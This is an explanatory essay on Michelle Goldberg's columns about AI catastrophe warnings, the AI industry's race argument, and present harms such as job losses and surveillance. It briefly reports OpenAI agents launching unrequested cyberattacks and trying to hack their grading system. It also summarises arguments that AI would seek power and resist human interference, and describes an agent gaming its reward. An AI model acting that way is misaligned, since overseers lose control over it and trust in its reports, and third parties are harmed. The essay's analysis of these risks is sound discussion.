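# Michelle Goldberg on AI catastrophe warnings and industry hype

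## Who is Michelle Goldberg, and what has the columnist said about AI catastrophe since 2023?

Michelle Goldberg (born 1975) is an American journalist and author who has written an opinion column for The New York Times since September 2017. Before that, Goldberg was a senior writer at Salon and The Nation and a columnist for The Daily Beast and Slate, and wrote books on Christian nationalism, the international fight over reproductive rights and the yoga teacher Indra Devi. According to a note under QOSHE's copy of *He Studied Cognitive Science at Stanford* (2026), one of the columns on AI, Goldberg was also part of the team that won the 2018 Pulitzer Prize for public service for reporting on workplace sexual harassment. On the Times author page in 2024, Goldberg described having a "left-leaning, feminist point of view" and a particular interest in the rise of authoritarianism, the state of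 the progressive movement and changing gender relations, but did not list technology. Goldberg writes about AI mainly as a political subject, focusing on the wealth of the companies that build it and their influence on government.

### The warnings of 2023

In the debate over AI, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The think tank Brookings, in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), traces the worry to 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine smarter than its makers designs a better machine, which designs a better one again, until human intelligence is far behind. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned of systems that could out-invent scientists and manipulate political leaders.

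Worry about AI catastrophe reached a mass audience in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks did much to make today's AI possible, left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Hinton.

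So did the heads of several companies that build the most advanced AI. The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Much of the later suspicion about such warnings began because all three were racing to build the technology they had just described as a possible cause of extinction. A chief executive who gives this warning while raising money for the next model invites questions about motive that Hinton, who had given up a job before speaking out, does not.

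Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making a more extreme argument for years. A self-taught writer, he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to bring about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a computer system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In 1998 Yudkowsky had declared, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," referring to the moment when technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. He later reversed himself, and has since argued that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone unless someone first solves the alignment problem of making its goals match human values. He makes the case most fully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares.

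According to Konstantinou's review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems will outperform people in most economically and strategically important areas, either by improving themselves without human help or by starting to work well far outside their training conditions. They argue that greater ability does not bring better values, because a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Training does not solve this problem, in their view, because it rewards helpful behavior only in the training environment. They compare training to evolution, which gave humans appetites that helped them reproduce in the ancestral world but now lead them to use birth control and artificial sweetener.

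The field calls the remaining step instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI system's final goal, more power and fewer rivals would help it reach that goal, so systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and protect themselves from interference. Humans could interfere, and they take up resources, so extinction would follow even without malice. Yudkowsky puts the odds of extinction at 99.5 percent, and Soares puts them above 95 percent. They concede that they cannot say how events will unfold, and claim certainty only about the outcome.

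Konstantinou finds two weak points. First, the comparison with evolution relies on the huge number of preferences a mind could have, which doesn't show which preferences future systems are likely to have. Second, the argument from instrumental convergence assumes that a system that seeks some power will seek as much as possible. A person who wants to cross a street has no reason to conquer the city, even if owning it would make the crossing slightly easier. These objections weaken the case for near-certainty more than the case that there is a risk. Konstantinou does not share the two men's confidence, but he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss them.

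A more modest version of the worry is based on the trouble developers already have specifying tasks, not on a theory of what machines will want. Brookings describes a program that developers trained to collect points in a racing game because they assumed this would lead it to win. It learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The damage from such an error is limited in a narrow system, but it might not be in a system more capable than people.

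Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, a remedy as drastic as their forecast. In an essay for Time, Yudkowsky accepted that governments might have to enforce a moratorium by destroying data centers that broke it, even at the risk of war with a nuclear power. Konstantinou points out that if AI keeps needing less computing power, a dangerous system might one day run in a small facility that is hard to find, and enforcement could then require surveillance on an enormous scale. People who fear AI because it strengthens the surveillance state might therefore want to slow it down, as Yudkowsky does, but be repelled by how a ban would be enforced.

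Neither Hinton nor Yudkowsky has withdrawn the warning. Hinton still says that AI may escape human control, though without Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The 2025 book remains the clearest guide to Yudkowsky's views.

### Three ways to take a warning

A listener can take a warning of this kind as sincere, as self-serving or as a distraction from present harms.

There is little reason to doubt that Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down frontier research, believes his warnings. The lab leaders' sincerity is harder to judge. Hassabis has called the chance that AI leads civilization to destroy itself "definitely non-zero and probably non-negligible", and Amodei has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Konstantinou raises the possibility that "we should just take them at their word", in which case they know the danger and are going ahead anyway. They could justify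 this with the race argument, which holds that a dangerous technology must be built because a worse actor will otherwise build it first. Someone could sincerely believe that argument while getting rich from acting on it.

On the self-serving reading, the warnings are a form of hype, meaning claims about AI's power or benefits that go beyond the evidence and serve those who sell it. A product that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors pay for power. Konstantinou jokes that anyone who believes Google is building a digital god should put their retirement savings into Google stock. He also notes that AI executives have called for regulation in general, while many resisted actual attempts at it, such as SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Neither observation proves insincerity, since a company can believe in a danger and still dislike a particular bill. Warnings from outside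 the industry can also help it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the Times Literary Supplement that Yudkowsky and Soares were probably strengthening the technology companies by "accidentally hyping their wares".

Critics who see warnings of AI catastrophe as a distraction care less about the motives behind them than about where public attention goes. They worry about neglect of present harms, the damage attributed to AI already in use, such as lost jobs, surveillance, cheating and fake video. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker called Yudkowsky and Soares "useful idiots" whose fantasies mirror those of Silicon Valley's own executives, and argued that existential risk draws attention away from more mundane and more serious threats. Brookings, in a milder critique in July 2025, accepted that the alignment problem was real and that developers would eventually have to solve it, but wanted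 policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks. That ranking relied heavily on the judgment that general intelligence was remote and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Progress since then has made that judgment outdated, so the case for putting present harms first now has to rest on how serious they are.

A warning about AI can be sincere, self-interested and distracting at once. An executive may believe the warning, profit from giving it and draw attention away from layoffs, all in one interview. Whether the warning is true is a separate question. The word "doomer", an informal and often dismissive name for someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, tends to obscure that distinction because it is used to judge the person without addressing the argument.

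Konstantinou takes the danger seriously but distrusts the men who describe it. His greater fear is that alignment will succeed, and that very powerful systems will then serve the interests of a few executives, investors and military leaders. That fear is closer to Goldberg's usual subjects than extinction is.

### The dated record

Goldberg's known writing on AI consists of three columns, all from a period of less than five months.

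The earliest column dates from late December 2025 and ran in the Daily Herald of Everett, Washington, on December 31. It is about which American party will speak for voters who want AI restrained. In *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?*, Goldberg (2025) says her own view is precisely summarized by a line from the right-wing commentator Matt Walsh, with whom she otherwise agrees on almost nothing: "We're sleepwalking into a dystopia". The harms she goes on to describe are harms to living people rather than human extinction. Human survival comes up directly only in an Emerson College poll of Pennsylvanians, 71 percent of whom said AI posed a threat to humanity. Goldberg reports the figure as evidence of public unease and does not say whether those respondents are right.

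The Times published the next column, *He Studied Cognitive Science at Stanford* (Goldberg, 2026), on February 16, 2026. It discusses *Data*, an off-Broadway play by Matthew Libby in which a programmer joins a secret project to win a government contract for a database tracking immigrants. The Daily Herald reprinted the column on February 19 as *Play probes dangers of confidence in 'our' AI tools* (Goldberg, 2026), in which Goldberg remarks that people who create AI and profit from it will "from time to time warn that it could destroy humanity". Of the three columns, only this one discusses such warnings at any length, and it does so by quoting Altman and Amodei.

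The latest column, "The Generation That Grew Up With A.I. Hates It", appeared on May 18, 2026. The World Socialist Web Site's *Socialism AI answers the New York Times* (2026) confirms the date and title. In the version The San Juan Daily Star carried, *The generation that grew up with AI hates it*, Goldberg describes young Americans' hostility to AI and blames a political system that gives them little say over it. She does not mention extinction.

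None of the three columns names Hinton or Yudkowsky, so they don't show what Goldberg thinks of either man. A limited search that excluded podcasts, interviews and social media found no Goldberg text on AI from before December 2025. A query about the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, where the writers' demands included limits on AI, found nothing by Goldberg. A few queries for June to December 2026 also found nothing by Goldberg on AI, including on that autumn's calls for a slowdown. Goldberg was still writing during that period, and an October 2026 column covered the Trump administration's treatment of immigrants and naturalized citizens.

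The available evidence therefore doesn't establish a shift in Goldberg's view since 2023, because no earlier statement of hers on the same question has turned up. Yudkowsky's reversal, by contrast, is plain from his 1998 declaration. Goldberg's December column gives catastrophe only a poll figure and a brief comparison with the nuclear bomb, her February column gives it several paragraphs, and her May column doesn't mention it. These differences don't show a trend, since a play about technologists and their excuses leads naturally to what technologists say about the end of the world, while a column about graduates booing a speaker does not. The gap before December 2025 is not evidence of a change either, because a political columnist can believe in a danger for years without writing about it.

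## Does Goldberg believe AI leaders who warn of catastrophe?

Goldberg has never said whether she thinks the lab leaders mean their warnings, but the argument in her December 2025 column only works if they do. She concedes that dread of a new technology often looks silly or overwrought in retrospect. But she argues that AI resembles the nuclear bomb, and differs from inventions such as the printing press, in that its creators "saw its destructive potential from the start" and still felt desperate to beat their competitors. In making this comparison, she does not claim that AI will be as deadly as the bomb.

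Goldberg's evidence is a 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk, which she takes from *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for A.I." By Goldberg's account, he wanted the dangerous technology to belong to a nonprofit that would support aggressive government regulation. Ten years later, she writes, Altman restructured OpenAI into a for-profit company and allied himself with Donald Trump, who signed an order meant to override state AI rules. She discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles.

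A private email is better evidence of belief than a public speech. OpenAI did not yet exist, so Altman had no AI product to advertise, although he was pitching a project to a very rich man and had reason to sound urgent. The restructuring supports Goldberg's complaint that he described a danger, named the protections it called for and later moved away from them. It doesn't show that his worry was insincere, because a person can drop a safeguard for money and still fear the danger it was meant to prevent.

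The comparison is weaker on necessity. The bomb's makers worked for a government at war, while technology companies compete mostly with other companies. The AI builders' excuse is as good as the physicists' only if the rival they fear is a hostile state, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues it is.

### The workers in "Data"

Goldberg begins the February 2026 column with the industry's employees. In Matthew Libby's play *Data*, the programmer Maneesh has written an algorithm with frightening predictive powers, which his company wants to use to win the immigration contract. His co-worker Riley laments, "I come here every day, and I make the world a worse place." Goldberg thinks most people who work on AI are making the world worse. When she saw the play in January, she doubted that many of them believed this, because the culture around them treats them as heroic explorers.

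Two resignations in the week before the column complicated that doubt. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left with an open letter saying that "the world is in peril" and describing constant pressure at work "to set aside what matters most". He planned to turn to community building and poetry. Another column, which HeraldNet carried the same month, quotes him on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Two days after Sharma's letter, Zoë Hitzig announced in a guest essay for the Times that she had left her research job at OpenAI. She described how the company's chatbot could use people's intimate data to target them with advertisements, and said she no longer believed OpenAI wanted her work on the outcomes she feared most.

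Only Sharma was warning about the fate of the world, and the lines Goldberg quotes do not specify the peril. Hitzig's complaint is about privacy and manipulation, and it would apply even if AI could not cause extinction. The two cases show that some people inside these companies have troubled consciences, but they are little evidence of whether the people who stayed expect a catastrophe.

Stronger evidence on that point came seven months later, in September 2026, when two senior Anthropic scientists publicly backed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company with a warning. Fortune (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the probability above 10 percent within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks,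 who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which is almost the same as what Goldberg wrote about the bomb.

These posts make it hard to argue that the staff are pretending, but they don't fully resolve Goldberg's original doubt, which was about guilt. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, in a passage that the computer scientist Cal Newport reproduced. Someone can fear extinction and still feel proud of working on safety at a company that is building the technology they fear, a comfort that Riley doesn't have in the play.

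Goldberg is most interested in the majority who stay and "the stories they tell themselves". Libby described one such story to her. He studied symbolic systems at Stanford, which combines computer science, philosophy and psychology, and was heartbroken when the data company Palantir turned him down for an internship. When he came across a 2017 Intercept article about Palantir's part in deportations, he wondered what he would have done if he had worked there. He told Goldberg the industry has an "air of inevitability": nobody can pause the technology, so "don't you want to be the person doing it?"

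Goldberg writes that the play captures the slick language in which technology leaders justify their projects "to the public and perhaps to themselves". That "perhaps" is the closest she comes to addressing whether they are sincere. If they are fooling themselves, they still see the danger but have convinced themselves that building AI is the responsible course.

The bluntest evidence she cites is another Altman remark from 2015, made shortly before he helped found OpenAI. He said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would come out of it in the meantime. Libby uses a slightly shortened version as the epigraph to his script. The line has so many qualifiers that it sounds half like a joke, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a considered forecast. The email to Musk from the same year is a better guide to what Altman thought.

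### Amodei's race argument

The fullest defense of building a technology one fears came from Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He asks readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks such a model could be only a year or two away. His version of the race argument can be set out in steps, though he does not number them himself:

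1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any one company does. If one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on.
2. An authoritarian state that got there first could repress its people without relying on human enforcers, who sometimes refuse orders, and could overpower other countries. Its lead might keep growing, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.
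3. Only comparably powerful AI could counter such a state. Nuclear deterrence might fail, for instance if AI found ways to detect and strike submarines.
4. Democracies are safer holders of this power, because they normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the population.
5. The United States and its allies are democracies of that kind.

He concludes that democracies must stay ahead, that they should not sell China advanced chips or chip-making tools, and that Anthropic is right to supply AI to American and allied defense and intelligence agencies.

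Goldberg rejects the fifth premise. She writes that the argument would be sounder if the United States were still "in any meaningful sense, part of a coalition of democracies", rather than a country under "an aspiring autocrat" whom the technology industry helps keep in power. She does not dispute the dangers Amodei lists or suggest that China would use AI well. She points out that Alex, the manager in *Data*, defends the immigration contract in similar terms, citing China's social credit system and Russian disinformation to justify building the tools of authoritarianism at home.

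Some of the argument still holds if Goldberg is right about the United States, because it rests on a comparison. A democracy in decline might still be a less dangerous owner of powerful AI than the Chinese Communist Party, and that could be enough to justify staying ahead. It would not justify giving an American security agency a better surveillance system. Goldberg's objection is strongest there, and the play is about a surveillance contract.

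Amodei anticipated more of this than her summary suggests. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies, including his own, further down the list. He notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and he compares AI weapons to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate." He would support a new civil liberties law, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, because it might be legal for the government to record conversations in public places, and AI could sort through the recordings to work out who is loyal. He wants great caution with fully autonomous weapons, since a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to obey.

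Both writers fear an American surveillance state. Amodei expects laws and norms to restrain the government, but Goldberg has little confidence that the government in power will let them do so.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The disagreement was soon tested in practice. Anthropic was already working for the Defense Department, and HeraldNet's other February column repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had helped the military capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But the company would not give up its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic faced the possibility that the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court. On March 26 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, with a seven-day stay so that the government could appeal.

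This episode gives some support to each side. Anthropic risked a great deal of business to keep two limits that Amodei had defended in print a month earlier, which makes it harder to argue that they were just for show. Goldberg's doubt about the fifth premise also looks stronger, because the administration fought a company over restraints that, in Amodei's view, any democracy should want. But a court stepped in, and judges can still rule against the Pentagon, so at least one of the safeguards in the fourth premise remains.

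Anthropic kept its general position after the dispute. In a May 2026 paper on AI leadership, it again argued that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

### The turn toward slowing down

Goldberg also complained that Amodei treated his "hellish possibilities" less as reasons to slow down than as reasons to stay ahead of China. This was a fair summary of his position in January. Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought at most a slight slowdown was possible, in which democracies would deny chips to their rivals and use part of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

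Eight months later, Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then.

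Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

This partly answers Goldberg's second complaint, since Amodei now treats the danger as a reason to slow down. It does not answer her first complaint. Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting the training of new models. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The September plan is also meant to preserve the American lead.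 If anything, the fifth premise now matters more, because the November proposals depend on the United States government to write and enforce the rules.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes closest to Goldberg's reading of Amodei. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also objects to the plan for evaluators, which Amodei had likened to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that enforcement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check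 Enron. Amodei's turn to legislation in November partly addresses this objection, but not Karpf's other charge, that Amodei favors rules that would make competitors adopt what Anthropic already does.

### Warnings as advertising

Other critics doubt even the lab leaders' sincerity. In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, Newport accused them of "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their products could destroy the economy or the species, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders.

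The race argument is meant to offer a third position, in which a company believes in the danger but also believes that its own withdrawal would make things worse. Newport treats this as a pose and tells the companies to stop pretending to be reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology. Goldberg says which part of the argument fails, so hers is the better reply to someone who sincerely holds it.

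In September, after the posts by Anthropic's staff, Newport himself came round to something like Goldberg's position on motive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he allows that OpenAI's hopes of a stock market listing may have played some part in its reckless experiments. But he writes that the more he talks to people connected to these companies, the more he believes that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behavior. He still maintains that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and he dismisses AI that improves itself as an old Silicon Valley trope. That dismissal looks weak in a year when AI has been speeding up its own development.

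The commercial case against the warnings rests partly on timing. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, from May 2026, notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after Amodei published his January essay. The timing is awkward, but investors are unlikely to have committed that much money because of an essay. Fortune (2026) argued more carefully in January that Amodei's remedies suit Anthropic's brand even if he is sincere. It noted that he kept returning to the "constitution" the company has written for Claude, which sets Claude apart from competitors' models.

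The media critic Jeff Jarvis (2026) is harsher in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, where he reserves the word "doomers" for technologists who claim that their own product could doom humankind and that they should therefore have "unfettered control" of it. The second claim does not fit Amodei well, since by November he was asking for laws that would bind his own company.

Goldberg could have made a similar argument. Anthropic received its $30 billion within days of her February column, but she doesn't mention it. She remarks that the people who warn about AI also profit from it, but she never offers this as a reason to disbelieve them. She is also less inclined than Newport to think the technology is weaker than its makers say. When she first saw *Data*, she had no idea whether an algorithm like Maneesh's might soon exist. Then she read in The Atlantic about Mantic, a startup whose AI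 outperforms many of the best human forecasters in politics, sports and entertainment, and the play began to seem "almost prophetic".

Goldberg treats the warnings as admissions. Altman and Amodei have said what they think AI could do, and she faults them for continuing to build it. Their warnings are evidence of what they believed, and Altman's would count against him even if AI never came close to ending the world, so Goldberg can make the charge without saying how likely that is. Her skepticism is directed at the reassurances. She calls Anthropic only the most "seemingly" responsible of the AI giants, and she sets out to refute Amodei's account of why the building must continue, not his list of dangers.

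## How does Goldberg weigh present harms against the industry's promises?

Goldberg's case against AI rests mostly on damage readers can already see. Her December 2025 column endorses a post by Matt Walsh, who followed the line about "sleepwalking" by asking whether people were really going to "lie down and let AI take everything from us". She then describes what AI is taking.

### Harms now, wonders later

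Goldberg begins with education, where schools use AI as a "dubious teaching aid" and students use it as a "plagiarism machine". AI also threatens artists' incomes and the basic humanity of the arts. Her example is an AI country musician who topped a Billboard chart in 2025. She writes that AI is already hurting employment and that job seekers have to get through a "demoralizing AI-clogged morass". Fake video warps the public's sense of shared reality. Data centers damage the environment and push up electricity prices. Chatbots appear to induce psychosis in some users and, in extreme cases, to encourage suicide. Governments and companies can use AI for surveillance on an astonishing scale. She calls this list a "very partial accounting".

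Goldberg gives most of these harms a sentence or less, with little evidence, and they differ greatly in kind. Anyone would count a suicide that a chatbot encouraged as a harm, but a listener who enjoys the country song may not think AI has ruined anything. The list shows how many parts of life AI has reached, but not how much damage it has done in total.

Goldberg begins with AI's benefits but gives them less space than its harms. She writes that AI "obviously has beneficial uses, especially medical ones", and that it may be better than people at identifying localized cancers in medical images. She then asks what the public gets in return for the degradation of so much that makes life worth living. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the rate of new wonders being achieved will be immense". He suggested that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to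 colonize space the next. Goldberg answers that OpenAI's most prominent announcements for ChatGPT in 2025 included custom porn and a shopping feature.

This contrast is a little unfair, because Altman was forecasting 2035 and one year's consumer products can't refute that. But the products show what OpenAI expected people to pay for in the meantime, and they support Goldberg's complaint about timing, since the public is bearing the harms now for benefits that may come later.

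### Is talk of catastrophe a distraction?

The Emerson College poll that Goldberg cites found everyday worries as well as fear for humanity. Most respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and pluralities thought it would harm the economy and the environment. Goldberg finds it notable that 59 percent of health care workers were pessimistic about AI, because health care is one of the fields where it shows the most promise. The 71 percent of respondents who endorsed the phrase "a threat to humanity" could have been thinking of extinction, mass unemployment or a colder and less human way of life.

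Goldberg does not say in any of the three columns that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. In February, she listed the dangers in Dario Amodei's essay without ranking them. AI systems could turn against humankind or help someone build biological weapons, and governments could use them to create a digital panopticon or propaganda so well targeted that it would amount to brainwashing. The panopticon and the propaganda are larger versions of the surveillance and fake video on her December list. Seeing today's harms as the beginning of something worse would give her little reason to think that attention to one must come at the expense of the other.

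Other critics on the left do treat them as competing concerns. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept, responded to the September calls for a slowdown from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk. Lennard argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers was spreading and campaigners were winning bans on AI in classrooms.

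The timing has another explanation, since OpenAI's agents had recently carried out the cyberattacks that Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down. The warnings also didn't end the fight over data centers. In *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, published in The Nation a month later, Cohen (2026) described possible presidential candidates who had taken up the cause, and argued that it could unite red and blue areas, and rural and urban ones. One article can't measure public attention, but the prediction that people would forget about data centers looks doubtful.

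Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is closer to Goldberg's approach. The left-wing magazine argues that AI clearly could cause many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have so much power over humanity's future.

### Altman's promises a year later

In 2026, AI produced far more than porn and shopping. On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had relied on it for decades without such a proof.

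The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half, the "mass gap", is the claim that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. It was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's article *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that month. In their assessment, Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work its proof relies on. That complaint resembles Goldberg's charge of plagiarism, though it concerns work in physics and mathematics.

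The proof is directly relevant to Altman's promise, but it doesn't amount to "solving high-energy physics". It gives a rigorous basis to a theory physicists already used, and it leaves out the quarks that make up ordinary matter. Still, an advance of this size within 17 months of Altman's June 2025 promise makes the promise hard to dismiss as empty.

OpenAI had another such result in September. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that its models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for flowing fluids. Only three years earlier, the company was saying its models were good at grade-school math. Mukunda warns against extending that trend, because the more people know, the harder it becomes to learn more. This is a reasonable caution about when Altman's wonders will arrive, particularly space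 colonization, which needs rockets and habitats as well as ideas, but it gives no reason to think the wonders have stopped.

Goldberg's medical concession has also gained support. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women in The Lancet. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists working without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. Goldberg had suggested that AI might be better than humans at this work, whereas the trial tested whether radiologists do better with AI's help.

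These results weaken the charge that the industry's promises are empty, but they don't settle who benefits. Interim results from the Swedish trial had shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload. A health service could use the saved time to screen more women, shorten waiting lists or employ fewer radiologists, and the technology doesn't determine which. By contrast, Goldberg writes in the May column that American health insurers use AI to decide which treatments they will cover, and that some patients waited weeks longer for procedures in a Medicare pilot program that used it for prior authorization. If an insurer mainly wants to spend less, an AI system could become much better at reading medical records without making those patients any better off.

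### The graduates who booed

By May 2026, Goldberg was writing about the people who feel the harms she had listed earlier. Graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, when he told them that AI would "touch everything" and become part of how people work whatever path they chose. Goldberg thinks the graduates heard a threat, though Schmidt may have meant to promise opportunity. A week earlier, students at the University of Central Florida had booed the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield for calling AI "the next industrial revolution".

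She supports this with polls. In one recent report, only 18 percent of Generation Z felt hopeful about AI, and almost half said its risks outweighed its benefits. In a New York Times poll, 47 percent of voters under 30 rated AI "mostly bad", a higher share than in any other age group. Goldberg finds it telling that the generation most exposed to AI seems to like it least. But exposure may not be the main reason, because young people are also looking for their first jobs. The column's title, which says a whole generation hates AI, overstates the poll results, since 47 percent is not a majority.

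Goldberg gives a political explanation for Americans' hostility to AI. Stanford researchers compared 30 countries and found that trust in the government to regulate AI was lowest in the United States. People elsewhere, she writes, tend to feel better about the technology when the state tries to make sure it benefits them. The comparison makes it harder to attribute Americans' dislike to a simple fear of new things, but it doesn't prove that regulation makes people like AI. A country's trust in its government could affect both its confidence in regulation and its feelings about AI.

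### The evidence on jobs

Goldberg takes her main economic figure from the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that had counted almost 120,000 AI-linked job losses in the United States since the previous year. She adds that entry-level positions are disappearing and that some technology companies have cut workers' benefits to pay for AI.

A later count is similar in scale. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Both figures depend partly on the reasons companies give, and an executive may credit AI for a layoff rather than admit that sales are weak. Both are also small compared with total layoffs. The World Socialist Web Site reports that American employers announced more than 300,000 job cuts for all reasons in the first four months of 2026. It says AI was the leading reason they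 gave for the second month in a row.

Goldman also estimated that construction jobs connected with data centers were 319,000 above trend. That is more than the count of AI layoffs, but these jobs don't help a customer service worker who cannot retrain as an electrician, and many will end when the buildings are finished. The wider labor market was weak but not collapsing. In November 2026, unemployment was 4.0 percent, hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000.

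Goldberg's claim about young people is better supported than any claim of general job loss. In August 2026, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published a study whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". It nevertheless found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad sign that AI had substantially cut hiring in Canada. Hiring of young people there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause. The graduates in Arizona had good reason to worry about finding a job, but researchers have not settled how much of the difficulty comes from AI.

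### Political money and the "coercive" message

Goldberg argues that the industry is responding to public anger by buying influence. In the May column, she quotes Politico's report that groups supporting AI and cryptocurrency were "already becoming the most dominant players on the political battlefield". They spend heavily on candidates of both parties, often through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Politico's description combines AI with crypto, so it doesn't show how much of this power is AI's alone. Goldberg finds this spending ironic because she thinks the industry's attempts to game democracy are a large part of why people dislike it.

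Investment also gives politicians a reason to be friendly to the AI industry. In December, Goldberg noted that Amazon planned to spend at least $20 billion on data centers in Pennsylvania, which Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, promotes as the largest private investment in the state's history. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had meanwhile proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" with parental controls on chatbots and limits on AI in mental health counseling. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had suggested a moratorium on new data centers. Neither party had a settled position, so voters who wanted AI restrained could not tell which one would represent them.

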